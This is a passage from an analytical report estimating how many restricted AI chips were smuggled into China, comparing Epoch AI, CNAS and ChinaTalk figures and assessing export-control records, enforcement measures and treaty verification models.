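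For 2024, Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges, about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that sellers of this kind handle about 82 percent of the trade and that users arrange the rest privately. Dividing by 0.82 raises the total to about 146,000.

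For 2025 it widened the range to 20 to 200 sellers because fewer reports counted them. It also allowed for larger sellers between April and July, when US controls blocked the H20. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips during that period, nearly $400 million of it through one reseller, Gate of the Era. Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips.

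The resale method gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Its main weakness is that journalists see offers more often than deliveries. Two sellers may advertise the same stock, and a chip that passes through three brokers can appear in the sales of all three. Sellers also have reason to exaggerate how much they can supply.

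Epoch AI combined the two results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate, and got a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It estimates that the median is about a third of all the computing power in China and 3 percent of the world's.

The combined median is closer to the higher of the two results, even though the lower one has more weight. Both methods occasionally produce very large totals, and averaging the simulations pulls the median towards them. Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high result from one method is often averaged with a low result from the other. The narrower interval overstates the precision if the two methods tend to be wrong in the same direction, which they may be because they share some evidence. Five of the listed cases count as evidence of both diversion and resale, and some of the chips that the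 Financial Times saw on sale may have come from the Super Micro scheme.

### Comparison with CNAS and ChinaTalk

Early estimates were much lower. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China* found that smuggling was limited but might grow. In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It modelled two routes, one through shell companies that re-export small orders and the other through front companies that pose as cloud providers and buy in bulk.

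CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave their stock, server listings averaged around 1,200 GPUs and card listings around 400. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls these data patchy and likely unreliable.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gave a median estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. The same model gave 240,000 before the news of the Super Micro charges, so one indictment raised the median by 30 percent.

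The table uses Epoch AI's versions of the three estimates, with medians first and 90 percent intervals in brackets, all in thousands.

| Period and unit | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136 (17–772) | 169 (66–440) |
| 2025, chips | 216 (123–388) | 280 (110–751) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103 (13–599) | 159 (64–419) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312 (176–565) | 480 (189–1,289) |
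| Both years, H100-equivalents | 452 (194–1,345) | 663 (294–1,593) |

Epoch AI's totals are higher partly because it estimated that smugglers moved more chips and assumed a more powerful mix. It assumed that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were H100s or H200s, compared with about 67 percent in the CNAS model, which included a larger share of older A100s. For 2025, it assumed that about half were B200s or B300s. Its chip count for 2025 is 30 percent higher than ChinaTalk's, and its total computing power is 54 percent higher.

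The cumulative figure of 452,000 is slightly too high on its own terms. ChinaTalk got it by adding 312,000 to CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips and treating all 140,000 as H100s. Using 103,000 for 2024 instead would lower the total to 415,000.

The three estimates are not independent, so their rough agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's result, and Epoch AI used CNAS's ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and their sales. All three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations, so an error in the early reporting could affect all of them.

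None of these totals includes chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, a practice US rules have generally allowed. ChinaTalk estimates that they rent about 1 million H100-equivalents this way, more than twice its estimate for smuggled chips. The totals would therefore not count chips in a Malaysian data centre that serves only Chinese customers, as long as the machines stay there.

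### Nvidia's denials

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing "nearly two tons" were easy to track, according to Quartz. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told lawmakers that diversion was happening and called it "a fact."

The weight argument applies to full racks, but most known cases involve smaller machines. Epoch AI's figure of 280,000 chips for 2025 would fill 35,000 eight-accelerator servers, weighing about 4,600 tonnes in total. That averages less than 13 tonnes a day, and one large cargo plane can carry more than 100 tonnes.

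When US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over the failed orders for Thailand, Nvidia said its checks had worked and that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. That appears to be true of those orders, but failed orders don't show how many other smugglers, if any, passed the checks.

By December 2026 Huang's position had shifted. He told senators that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). This fits Teter's evidence that Nvidia knows little after the first sale or two. It also weakens the earlier denial, since a company that can't locate its chips would have little evidence of diversion even if it was happening.

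### Reasons the estimates could be too high

Most of the known total still consists of allegations. Only one defendant in the Super Micro case, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, and Nvidia maintains that Megaspeed's missing chips were in storage. Epoch AI applies discounts to allow for both problems, but how large they should be is a matter of judgement.

Its conversion of dollars into chips may also overstate the number of chips. The Super Micro figures are $2.5 billion for 80,000 chips, or about $31,000 each. But the Dell servers that went to Russia cost about $34,000 per H100, and Malaysian import records put Megaspeed's GB300s at about $45,000 each. If half the Super Micro chips cost $34,000 and half cost $45,000, $2.5 billion would buy about 63,000, and the case would amount to 111,000 H100-equivalents instead of 141,000. This may overcorrect, because a GB300 is newer than a B200 and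 its price in a full rack includes more supporting equipment.

The Singapore cases have the same problem on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's chip counts for them imply a price of $25,000 per chip. At $34,000 per chip, the $390 million of transactions would cover about 11,500 chips instead of 15,600.

### Did Epoch AI count the same chips twice?

Epoch AI treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate flows. It noted that Company-1 and Megaspeed appeared to be different companies, and that Megaspeed reportedly bought from Aivres and directly from Nvidia. In December 2026 the US Department of Justice alleged that the Super Micro defendants had diverted servers on behalf of "Megaspeed and its customers", among others. According to Oreskovic, this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling.

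A chip would be counted twice if it was both in the $2.5 billion of Super Micro sales and among the chips that Megaspeed imported but Nvidia did not find. That could happen if Company-1 sold servers on to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. At most 50,000 chips could be counted twice, because Megaspeed's flow is the smaller of the two and contains that many. Epoch AI's assumed mix of chips is consistent with all 50,000 being counted twice, since each flow contains about 40,000 B200s and Super Micro's also includes more than enough older chips to match Megaspeed's other 10,000.

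| Overlap between the two flows | Known total, H100-equivalents | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 282,000 | – |
| 1,256 servers with eight B200s each | 257,000 | −9% |
| Half of Megaspeed's missing chips | 226,500 | −20% |
| All of Megaspeed's missing chips | 171,000 | −39% |

The second row adds the two orders that Inquisitr reports from the new indictment, one for more than 1,000 servers and one for 256. It is unclear whether either purchase took place or whether the servers held B200s.

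The missing chips are unlikely to overlap completely with those in the smuggling cases. The count of missing chips is based on Malaysian and Indonesian records of Megaspeed's own imports. Prosecutors say that Shuwei Shao used other companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed, so those servers may never have appeared under Megaspeed's name. Some of the missing hardware may also be the GB300s that arrived in November 2025. If each rack held 72 chips, the GB300s were a different product from the eight-accelerator servers in most smuggling cases.

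Removing Megaspeed altogether would lower the rough diversion calculation by 29 percent, from 612,000 to 434,000. The same percentage reduction would lower Epoch AI's median diversion estimate from 530,000 to about 375,000. The combined estimate would fall by less, because the resale part would not change. With weights of 60 and 40 percent, it would fall by about 15 percent, to around 560,000.

But the indictment also makes it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, a possibility that Epoch AI had discounted by about half. If they all did and none were counted twice, the rough calculation would rise by 29 percent, to 790,000. The new charges could therefore justify raising or lowering the estimate by the same amount, and a list of serial numbers for both flows would settle which.

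### Could national statistics have shown smuggling on this scale?

The 280,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2025 would be worth about $8.7 billion to $12.6 billion, at $31,000 to $45,000 each. The table compares this with recorded trade in the same year, converting ringgit at 4.3 to the dollar and extrapolating Taiwan's exports from its January to August total.

| Recorded trade in 2025 | Value ($ billion) | Smuggled chips as a share |
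|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's computer imports (heading 8471), according to TradeInt | 17.6 | 49–71% |
| Malaysia's imports from Taiwan, all goods | 34 | 26–37% |
| Malaysia's exports to China and Hong Kong, all goods | 66 | 13–19% |
| Taiwan's exports to the world, all goods | about 600 | 1.5–2% |

The first row suggests that the smuggled chips could not all have passed through Malaysia. ByteDance's subsidiary accounted for about $5.1 billion of Malaysian imports. If those were mostly computers, about $12.5 billion under heading 8471 would be left for all other buyers, including buyers of laptops. Some servers may have arrived under the code for parts, but Epoch AI's median still implies substantial smuggling through other countries or directly from the United States and Taiwan. The prosecuted cases include such routes.

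Exporters in Malaysia also can't have openly declared most of the chips as goods for China. Epoch AI's estimate rises by 111,000 chips between 2024 and 2025, worth $3.4 billion to $5 billion, or roughly RM15 billion to RM21 billion. Malaysia's recorded exports to China and Hong Kong grew by RM8.5 billion. Unless other exports fell, that growth could account for only about half of the increase in Epoch AI's estimate, even if it consisted entirely of smuggled servers.

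A smuggled flow is easier to see in mirror statistics when there is less honest trade around it. If only one side declares the smuggled goods, the gap is ln(1 + smuggled value ÷ honest trade). Gaps of around 10 percent are common in ordinary trade, so the smuggled goods must be worth more than about 10.5 percent of the honest trade to stand out. A flow of $8.7 billion would stand out if honest trade were below about $83 billion, and one of $12.6 billion would if it were below about $120 billion.

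On that test, the whole flow would have been visible even in Malaysia's trade in all goods with China and Hong Kong, as a gap of 12 to 17 percent, but only if every chip went through Malaysia, Malaysia recorded none of them leaving, and the importing side recorded all of them as coming from Malaysia. China assigns imports to their country of origin, so it would have recorded most of the chips as coming from Taiwan. If only a third of the chips went through Malaysia, the gap would be 4 to 6 percent, too small to distinguish from the effects of freight costs, delays and errors.

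A smaller flow would be visible in figures for computers alone, if China's data included Taiwanese computers imported by every route. Even then, a gap would appear only if importers declared the servers truthfully in China and exporters did not declare them elsewhere. National statistics could have revealed smuggling of this size under these conditions, but the lack of an obvious gap is not good evidence against Epoch AI's estimate.

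## What are governments changing in the records?

Malaysia has required a permit to send advanced US AI chips out of the country since July 2025. The United States has required a licence to send most of these chips to Malaysia since 19 November 2026. Both measures record a company's name and a chip model at points where ordinary trade records often include neither. Researchers and members of Congress have proposed further changes.

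| Measure | Blind spot | New record | Who would hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's permit (in force) | Second leg in transit or through a free zone | Permit application, 30-day notice | Malaysia's trade ministry |
| US licence for five countries (in force) | Hidden customer behind a genuine buyer | Licence application, or a report if the buyer is American | BIS |
| Approved carriers, digital waybills (proposed) | Second leg under a new waybill | One electronic waybill, notices of overdue goods | Carriers and BIS |
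| Serial-number registry (proposed) | No serial numbers | Owner of each chip | BIS |
| Location checks (proposed) | Disappearance after lawful import | Dated location readings | Chip maker or exporter, with reports to BIS |

### Malaysia's exit permit

Malaysia's trade ministry introduced the permit on 14 July 2025 under the Strategic Trade Act of 2010, using a clause that covers goods not on the official control list. The permit applies to exports, transshipment and transit, and requires 30 days' notice to the authorities. A server that is only transferred between planes in Kuala Lumpur therefore needs a permit, even though it isn't counted in Malaysia's trade totals.

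An exporter who plans to declare H200s as computer parts will not apply for a permit, so the ministry's files will mostly list honest exporters. The permit requirement is more useful after a seizure, because officers who find H200s in a crate at the airport can ask for the permit and don't have to prove that anyone broke US law.

The ministry also has no list of arrivals to compare with the permits. On 1 December 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked in parliament how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce its rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". Malaysia has asked the United States for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

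Malaysian customs should already have part of the answer in its import entries, which journalists used to add up Megaspeed's purchases. But officials would have to search the written descriptions, and they would miss any entry whose description doesn't name the chip.

Washington probably doesn't have a complete list either, because servers flown straight from Taiwan created no US filing until November.

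### The US licence rule

The US requirement comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect three days after its release. That left buyers almost no time to stock up, compared with the four months they had before the planned enforcement of the 2025 diffusion rule. Goods already in transit have a conditional 30-day grace period, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

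The rule requires a licence to export or re-export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the White House. A Taiwanese assembler shipping directly to Malaysia must now apply to BIS for a licence, and the application gives US officials a record of the sale.

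The rule on domestic transfers covers sales that customs records miss because the goods don't cross a border. In the Singapore case, two local companies allegedly acquired 917 servers through such sales. The new rule would require a licence for each sale of controlled servers to companies like these.

Licensing also makes violations easier to prove. In the ALX Solutions case, prosecutors have to show that the owners knew GPUs sent to Malaysian freight forwarders would go on to China. Today, shipping the same controlled chips to the same forwarder without a license would itself be a violation.

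The exception for American buyers is the weak point. Exporters need no licence if the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, although they must report the transaction. The exception spares companies such as Microsoft a licence application for each Malaysian data centre. But several of the companies in the smuggling prosecutions were American, including Hao Global in Houston and Janford Realtor in Tampa.

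A smuggler could set up a similar company with a Malaysian subsidiary and claim the exception. The ultimate-parent test should exclude Aivres, which supplied Megaspeed and is the Californian subsidiary of China's Inspur, but it would not exclude a front company whose owner on paper is an American. The exporter's report would give BIS a name to investigate, but only after the exporter had decided it didn't need a licence.

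### Chips that stay in Malaysia but work for China

The rule also covers data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import chips into Shenzhen could therefore rent them in Johor.

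An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. That is roughly 760 H200s (95 eight-accelerator servers) at about 15,800 TPP each, or about 333 B200s (42 servers).

The threshold applies jointly to data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips over several buildings. Data centres that already supply this much to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what users of shops and social media see, are exempt.

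Shipping records don't show who is using a chip or what it is computing. The evidence for this part of the rule will have to come from rental contracts, usage logs and the checks data centres must now make on who owns their customers. Most of those records will stay with the data centre unless BIS asks for them.

### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Both governments have promised to cooperate, and both have a lot to lose if they don't. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licensing requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

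Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country could help US officials check how companies there use AI chips (Tham, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). This goes further than Singapore's legal duties. Its ministries are also talking to affected companies (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). Singapore and the US have agreed to work on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026).

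Malaysia told data centres to comply with US AI chip restrictions, while Johari asked Washington to clarify the rules on licensing and on data centre services for third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government then announced that it would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). It has also ordered the operators of 117 approved data centre projects not to deal with Megaspeed or six affiliated companies on the US blacklist.

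Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation. He accepts that American companies making chips in Malaysia may have to export them only to the United States, but he rejects similar conditions on investors from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Because that dispute is mainly about chips made in Malaysia, and most smuggled accelerators come from Taiwan, Malaysia could keep this position and still share its import records.

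If it did, the two governments could repeat the Megaspeed subtraction for a whole country. BIS would know how many chips it had licensed for Malaysia, and Malaysia's trade ministry would know how many it had permitted to leave. Adding sales reported under the American exception to the licensed total, then subtracting the permitted exports, would give the number of newly imported chips that should still be in Malaysia. At present, each government has only its own figures.

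### Certified sellers and approved carriers

Barath Harithas, formerly of the Washington think tank CSIS, has proposed changes to how chips are sold and shipped. Harithas's paper, *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, divides smuggling into four stages (purchase, customs evasion, exit from the port and transshipment) and identifies 11 tactics. Harithas argues that smuggling is probably more common than officials suspect because smugglers can combine these tactics.

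Under the proposal, only certified distributors could sell the chips, and only approved logistics companies could carry them. The seller would name the carrier at the point of sale, and a digital waybill would make the paperwork harder to forge. If a shipment didn't arrive on time, the carrier would have to tell BIS, which could send someone to investigate.

Overdue notices would help in cases like that of the European goods bound for Central Asia that never left Russia. They would help less with pass-through companies such as Company-1 in the Super Micro case, because those companies receive their servers. Certifying sellers would not have been enough in that case either, since two of the accused were senior staff at the seller.

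Harithas also recommends regional teams that combine BIS staff with customs officers on loan from other countries. Such a team might have helped in Keelung, where the end-user agreement contradicted the export declaration.

### Serial numbers and random inspections

CNAS has proposed that BIS keep a registry of controlled chips and inspect a random sample of them. Owners would have to report sales and re-exports, so BIS could trace each serial number to a company that had to present the chip for inspection on request.

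Random sampling needs surprisingly few checks. If a fraction *d* of the chips at a large site is missing, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one missing chip is about:

1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If a tenth of a company's servers are missing, 30 random checks will find at least one missing server about 96 percent of the time. If one in a hundred is missing, 30 checks will find one only 26 percent of the time, and it takes about 300 checks to reach 95 percent. Sampling is therefore likely to expose a company that has sold much of its stock, but it will often miss one that has sold a few servers.

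This arithmetic holds only if inspectors can tell a real server from a dummy like those in the Super Micro case. They would need to arrive unannounced, choose the machines themselves and switch them on. A registry also can't stop an export as it happens unless customs forms start to include serial numbers.

### Location checks built into chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved somewhere unauthorised or that someone had tampered with the mechanism.

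One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies with a cryptographic signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance from the server. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least about 25 milliseconds to reply.

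Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a smuggler in China can't fake a quick reply without the chip's secret key. But a smuggler can disconnect the chip. A missing reply might mean theft, a power cut or a data centre that keeps its machines offline for security, and someone would have to visit to find out. The method also does little about older chips that can't run the check.

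Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that chips should have no backdoors or kill switches because hackers would exploit them. This objection is stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks, which don't require the ability to disable the chip. Nvidia also worries about sales. Chinese regulators summoned the company that July over alleged security risks in the H20, and buyers elsewhere may dislike hardware that reports to an American company.

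Nvidia has since developed software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays, which suggests that location verification is technically workable. But the software is optional, so a smuggler would not install it.

### A goods code for accelerators

Neither the US rule nor Malaysia's permit creates an HS code for accelerators, so public trade totals will continue to mix AI servers with ordinary computers. A worldwide code proposed now would probably not take effect until about 2033. The World Customs Organization, which maintains the HS, has already settled the edition that takes effect in January 2028, and it normally revises the codes about every five years.

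Individual countries could act sooner by adding digits to their own customs codes. If both Taiwan and Malaysia did so, analysts could compare the two countries' records of the same AI hardware. The new codes would need a performance threshold, like the one in the US duty of January 2026, and would still depend on traders declaring their goods honestly.

### Who checks the records?

More records help only if someone reads them. BIS's budget, which covers every kind of controlled export, was $191 million in fiscal 2025 and $235 million in fiscal 2026. The 2026 budget would buy about 590 AI servers. In 2025, BIS had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered both Southeast Asia and Australia.

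Speedmatrix alone received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology in a year. Taiwan's reported GPU exports to Malaysia from January to April 2025 were worth about as much as 16,000 servers. An officer checking 100 servers every working day would need almost eight months to check that many, with no time left for the rest of the region. Spending one working day at each of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects would take more than five months.

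The November rule adds licence applications and exporters' reports to this workload. Singapore's offer to help with checks may therefore matter as much as the rule. BIS could also focus on buyers whose orders look too large for their business, which is how Megaspeed first attracted attention.

### Do tighter rules only move the route?

Much of the burden of these measures falls on honest companies. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, warns that the US rule could end the region's data centre boom. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported that companies need clearer guidance on licensing.

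Delay is expensive because AI hardware loses value quickly. If servers lose a quarter of their value each year, a two-month wait for a licence on a $400 million order costs the buyer about $17 million. A large cloud company can absorb that loss more easily than a local one, and many of the largest are American and exempt.

Smugglers can move to countries that the rule does not name, such as Japan. The rule may also increase demand for smuggled chips, since Chinese companies that can no longer rent computing power abroad have more reason to buy them.

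Evidence from Russia suggests that new routes replace only part of the lost trade, and that those through Central Asia and the Caucasus replaced less than 10 percent. AI servers are easier to reroute than most of those goods because they are light for their value and travel by air. But a smuggler who leaves Malaysia gives up one of the few countries where an order for hundreds of servers looks normal.

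## Could customs records help verify an international limit on chip stockpiles?

Several research groups have proposed treaties under which governments would limit their AI chips or place them under international monitoring, but no such treaty exists yet. Inspectors could count the chips in the data centres a government declared, but they would also need evidence about any chips it kept secret. Trade records could supply some of that evidence, because most countries have to import AI chips. The standard of proof would be higher than in a smuggling case, where one diverted server is a violation, because inspectors would need a reliable total to verify a cap.

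### Trade records in the treaty proposals

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists customs data as one of ten ways to detect violations. Inspectors would look for a surge in GPU imports "far exceeding the known requirements of declared facilities". Malaysia's imports in early 2025 suggest this would be hard to judge, because inspectors would first need to know how many chips the country's new data centres could hold.

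Wasil and colleagues class customs data among the methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. That is true of other countries' export records, but the suspected country could withhold or alter its own import entries. Wasil and colleagues also note that a country could evade the method by making its own chips or using older ones.

Most proposals rely more on tracking chips from the factory than on detecting illegal trade. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Six would track chip production and seven would keep a registry of chip locations, but only two would try to detect illegal chip trade. Koopmanschap and Barten credit a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, among others, with the idea of tracking each chip from fabrication to installation. A 2025 proposal by Baker and others would track production, keep a registry, and measure chips'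 power use and network traffic.

One of the two proposals that cover illegal trade is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group. The draft includes sting operations and black-market monitoring, partly to check that governments are not buying smuggled chips for their own projects.

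*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chain of custody, in which companies document every transfer and period of storage along the supply chain. These records would also cover sales inside a country.

### Refrigerant gases under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits gases that damage the ozone layer. Since an amendment agreed in 2016, it has also covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. It calculates each country's use of a gas much as a chip inspector might calculate additions to a stockpile:

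consumption = production + imports − exports

Governments report these figures to the treaty's secretariat every year. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/12*, they acknowledged that importers' and exporters' figures can differ because of illegal trade as well as for innocent reasons. The decision invited importing countries to name their suppliers. It also told the secretariat to give each exporting country its partners' import figures, confidentially and only on request.

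Participation is patchy. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), only 25 of the 71 supplier countries that importers named for 2024 received the comparison data. Worldwide, countries reported exporting 642,927 tonnes of controlled substances that year and importing 607,251 tonnes, a difference of 5.5 percent. But importers did not name the source of 171,501 tonnes, almost five times the difference. Large gaps between pairs of countries can therefore go unnoticed even when world totals nearly match.

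The best-known comparison is of HFCs shipped from China to the European Union, which has its own import quotas. The figures below come from *Europe's most chilling crime* (2021) by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a London campaign group. The last column applies the logarithmic formula used for mirror gaps.

| Year | China's reported exports to the EU (tonnes) | EU's reported imports from China (tonnes) | Exports above imports | Raw gap |
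|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 57,735 | 51,859 | 11% | −0.11 |
| 2017 | 70,023 | 67,820 | 3% | −0.03 |
| 2018 | 120,751 | 54,955 | 120% | −0.79 |
| 2019 | 46,671 | 43,777 | 7% | −0.06 |
| 2020 | 48,678 | 42,902 | 13% | −0.13 |

The timing is consistent with smuggling, because the EU cut its HFC quota sharply in 2018. Importers without a quota had a reason to hide the gas, while exporters in China did not. EIA's undercover investigators also met traders in Romania who sold smuggled HFCs.

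The European Commission had already objected to an earlier comparison, which used Chinese data bought by the chemical industry. Its *Indications of illegal HFC trade* (2019) accepted that smuggling was happening but denied that the Chinese data could measure it. The data showed a gap in 2016, when there was little to gain from smuggling, but none in 2017, when there was at least as much to gain. They also showed suspiciously little gas going to landlocked countries such as Austria, perhaps because exporters listed the port of arrival as the destination.

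The Commission also disputed EIA's 2019 estimate that companies had exceeded the 2018 quota by 16 percent. EIA had made assumptions about production and stocks because companies' 2018 reports were not yet available. Companies later reported sales that count towards the quota equivalent to 100.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, well below EIA's 117.4 million.

The refrigerant manufacturers' trade group, EFCTC, agreed with EIA but found a smaller gap. EFCTC (2020) put China's 2018 exports 27 percent above the EU's imports, compared with 120 percent in EIA's table. The difference may be partly due to units, because EFCTC weighted each gas by its effect on the climate and EIA counted tonnes. EFCTC estimated total smuggling in 2018 at up to 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. It later recalculated the figure because of a "data integrity issue", according to Cooling Post's *Illegal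 refrigerant market hit 31MtCO2e in 2019*, and the new totals imply up to 42 million.

The 2018 spike is reasonable evidence that smuggling increased, but it does not show by how much. The gap almost closed in 2019 even though the quota had not been relaxed, which suggests that some of the spike was an error in the data. If a chip treaty depended on a comparison like this one, a government accused of cheating could raise the same objections the Commission did.

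Checks before shipment have produced more definite results. Under a voluntary scheme that 112 countries and the EU use, an exporting country can ask the importing country whether it wants a consignment. EIA's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026) reports that governments made 5,834 such queries in 2023 and 2024, and that the scheme has stopped an estimated 7,000 tonnes or more of illegal trade in ten years. Most trade still takes place outside the scheme.

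### Nuclear equipment

Nuclear safeguards are a closer model for chips because they cover individual transactions. Many countries report their exports of listed nuclear equipment, such as centrifuge components, to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) every three months under an agreement called the Additional Protocol. They give the quantity, the date and the intended place of use. The IAEA can then ask the importing government to confirm what it received.

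Analysts at the IAEA compare these declarations with other trade information, checking quantities, dates, names and addresses. If they find signs of an undeclared transfer, the agency raises it with the government concerned. *The use of trade statistics to map States' nuclear related industrial capabilities* (Marinova, Francis and colleagues, 2018) describes using trade data more broadly, to work out what nuclear equipment a country could make or import.

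HS codes are as imprecise for nuclear goods as they are for AI servers. The EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) publishes nuclear trade data drawn from UN trade statistics, with exporters' and importers' figures reconciled. JRC's *Commodity and country-based views* says the codes also cover non-nuclear goods.

*Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020* deals with this by estimating, for each code, the probability that the goods are a controlled item and the probability that the item is for nuclear use. If these were 20 percent and 10 percent, multiplying them would give a 2 percent chance that a shipment contained a controlled item for nuclear use. A chip cap would need only the first estimate, because every AI chip would count towards the limit whatever its use.

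A chip treaty could copy the reporting system in the IAEA's Additional Protocol. For example, Taiwan would report a sale of 800 accelerators to a named data centre in Malaysia, Malaysia would confirm their arrival, and an inspector could visit. Both reports could be true and the servers could still leave a month later, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case, so inspectors would have to return. Taiwan's exclusion from the UN might keep it from joining such a treaty in the normal way, but the IAEA already inspects nuclear sites there under an arrangement that includes the United States.

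### What is different about chips

Chips have a large advantage over refrigerants because very few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore count most chips at the factory, before anyone can misdeclare them.

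After that, chips are harder to follow than refrigerants, because a smuggler has to hide far less cargo for the same profit. An AI server worth $400,000 weighs about 130 kilograms, so it is worth roughly $3,000 a kilogram. That is more than 30 times the price of R404A, a common refrigerant that costs European service companies about €80 a kilogram.

Companies also replace AI chips every few years, so inspectors would need records of what happened to the old ones. A hidden stockpile would become outdated, but it might still be dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that dangerous AI capabilities may need less computing power over time, in which case a smaller or older stockpile would be enough.

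Trade records are least useful when a country makes its own chips, as China does. The Montreal Protocol had this problem with CFC-11, a banned gas once common in insulating foam. *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*, in Science News, reports that air samples from South Korea and Japan suggested eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes more of the gas a year from 2014 to 2017 than from 2008 to 2012. Rigby, a scientist quoted in *Banned CFC emissions tracked to eastern China* (Morton, 2019), said that without atmospheric monitoring "we would have no idea that new production was occurring."

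Chips leave no trace in the air, but they use a lot of electricity and give off heat. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

### When the government is the forger

In the smuggling cases, companies allegedly lied to suppliers and customs officers, but a government that broke a treaty could falsify the official records itself. It could tell its customs service to leave out certain imports, then change its electricity and company statistics to match. Mirror data would still be useful because the government could not change other countries' records without their help.

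| False claim by the government | Independent evidence |
|---|---|
| It imported fewer chips than it did | Exporting countries' records and makers' sales |
| It exported chips that in fact stayed | Import records of the supposed destination |
| It scrapped chips that still work | None, unless inspectors watched |
| It made fewer chips than it did | Factories' purchases of machines and materials |

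Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers several ways a government could produce chips secretly. It could understate a declared factory's output, install undeclared machines there or build a secret factory. Baker suggests checking declared factories against their designs for hidden rooms and monitoring their purchases. Customs data could help track those purchases, since much of the equipment comes from a few foreign suppliers.

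A government could also buy chips through a front company abroad, as smugglers do. The exporter's records would then show an ordinary sale to another country. If two governments' figures disagree, the gap alone does not show which is wrong. A rival could overstate its exports to a country to make it look as if that country had exceeded the limit.

### An invented example with 500,000 chips

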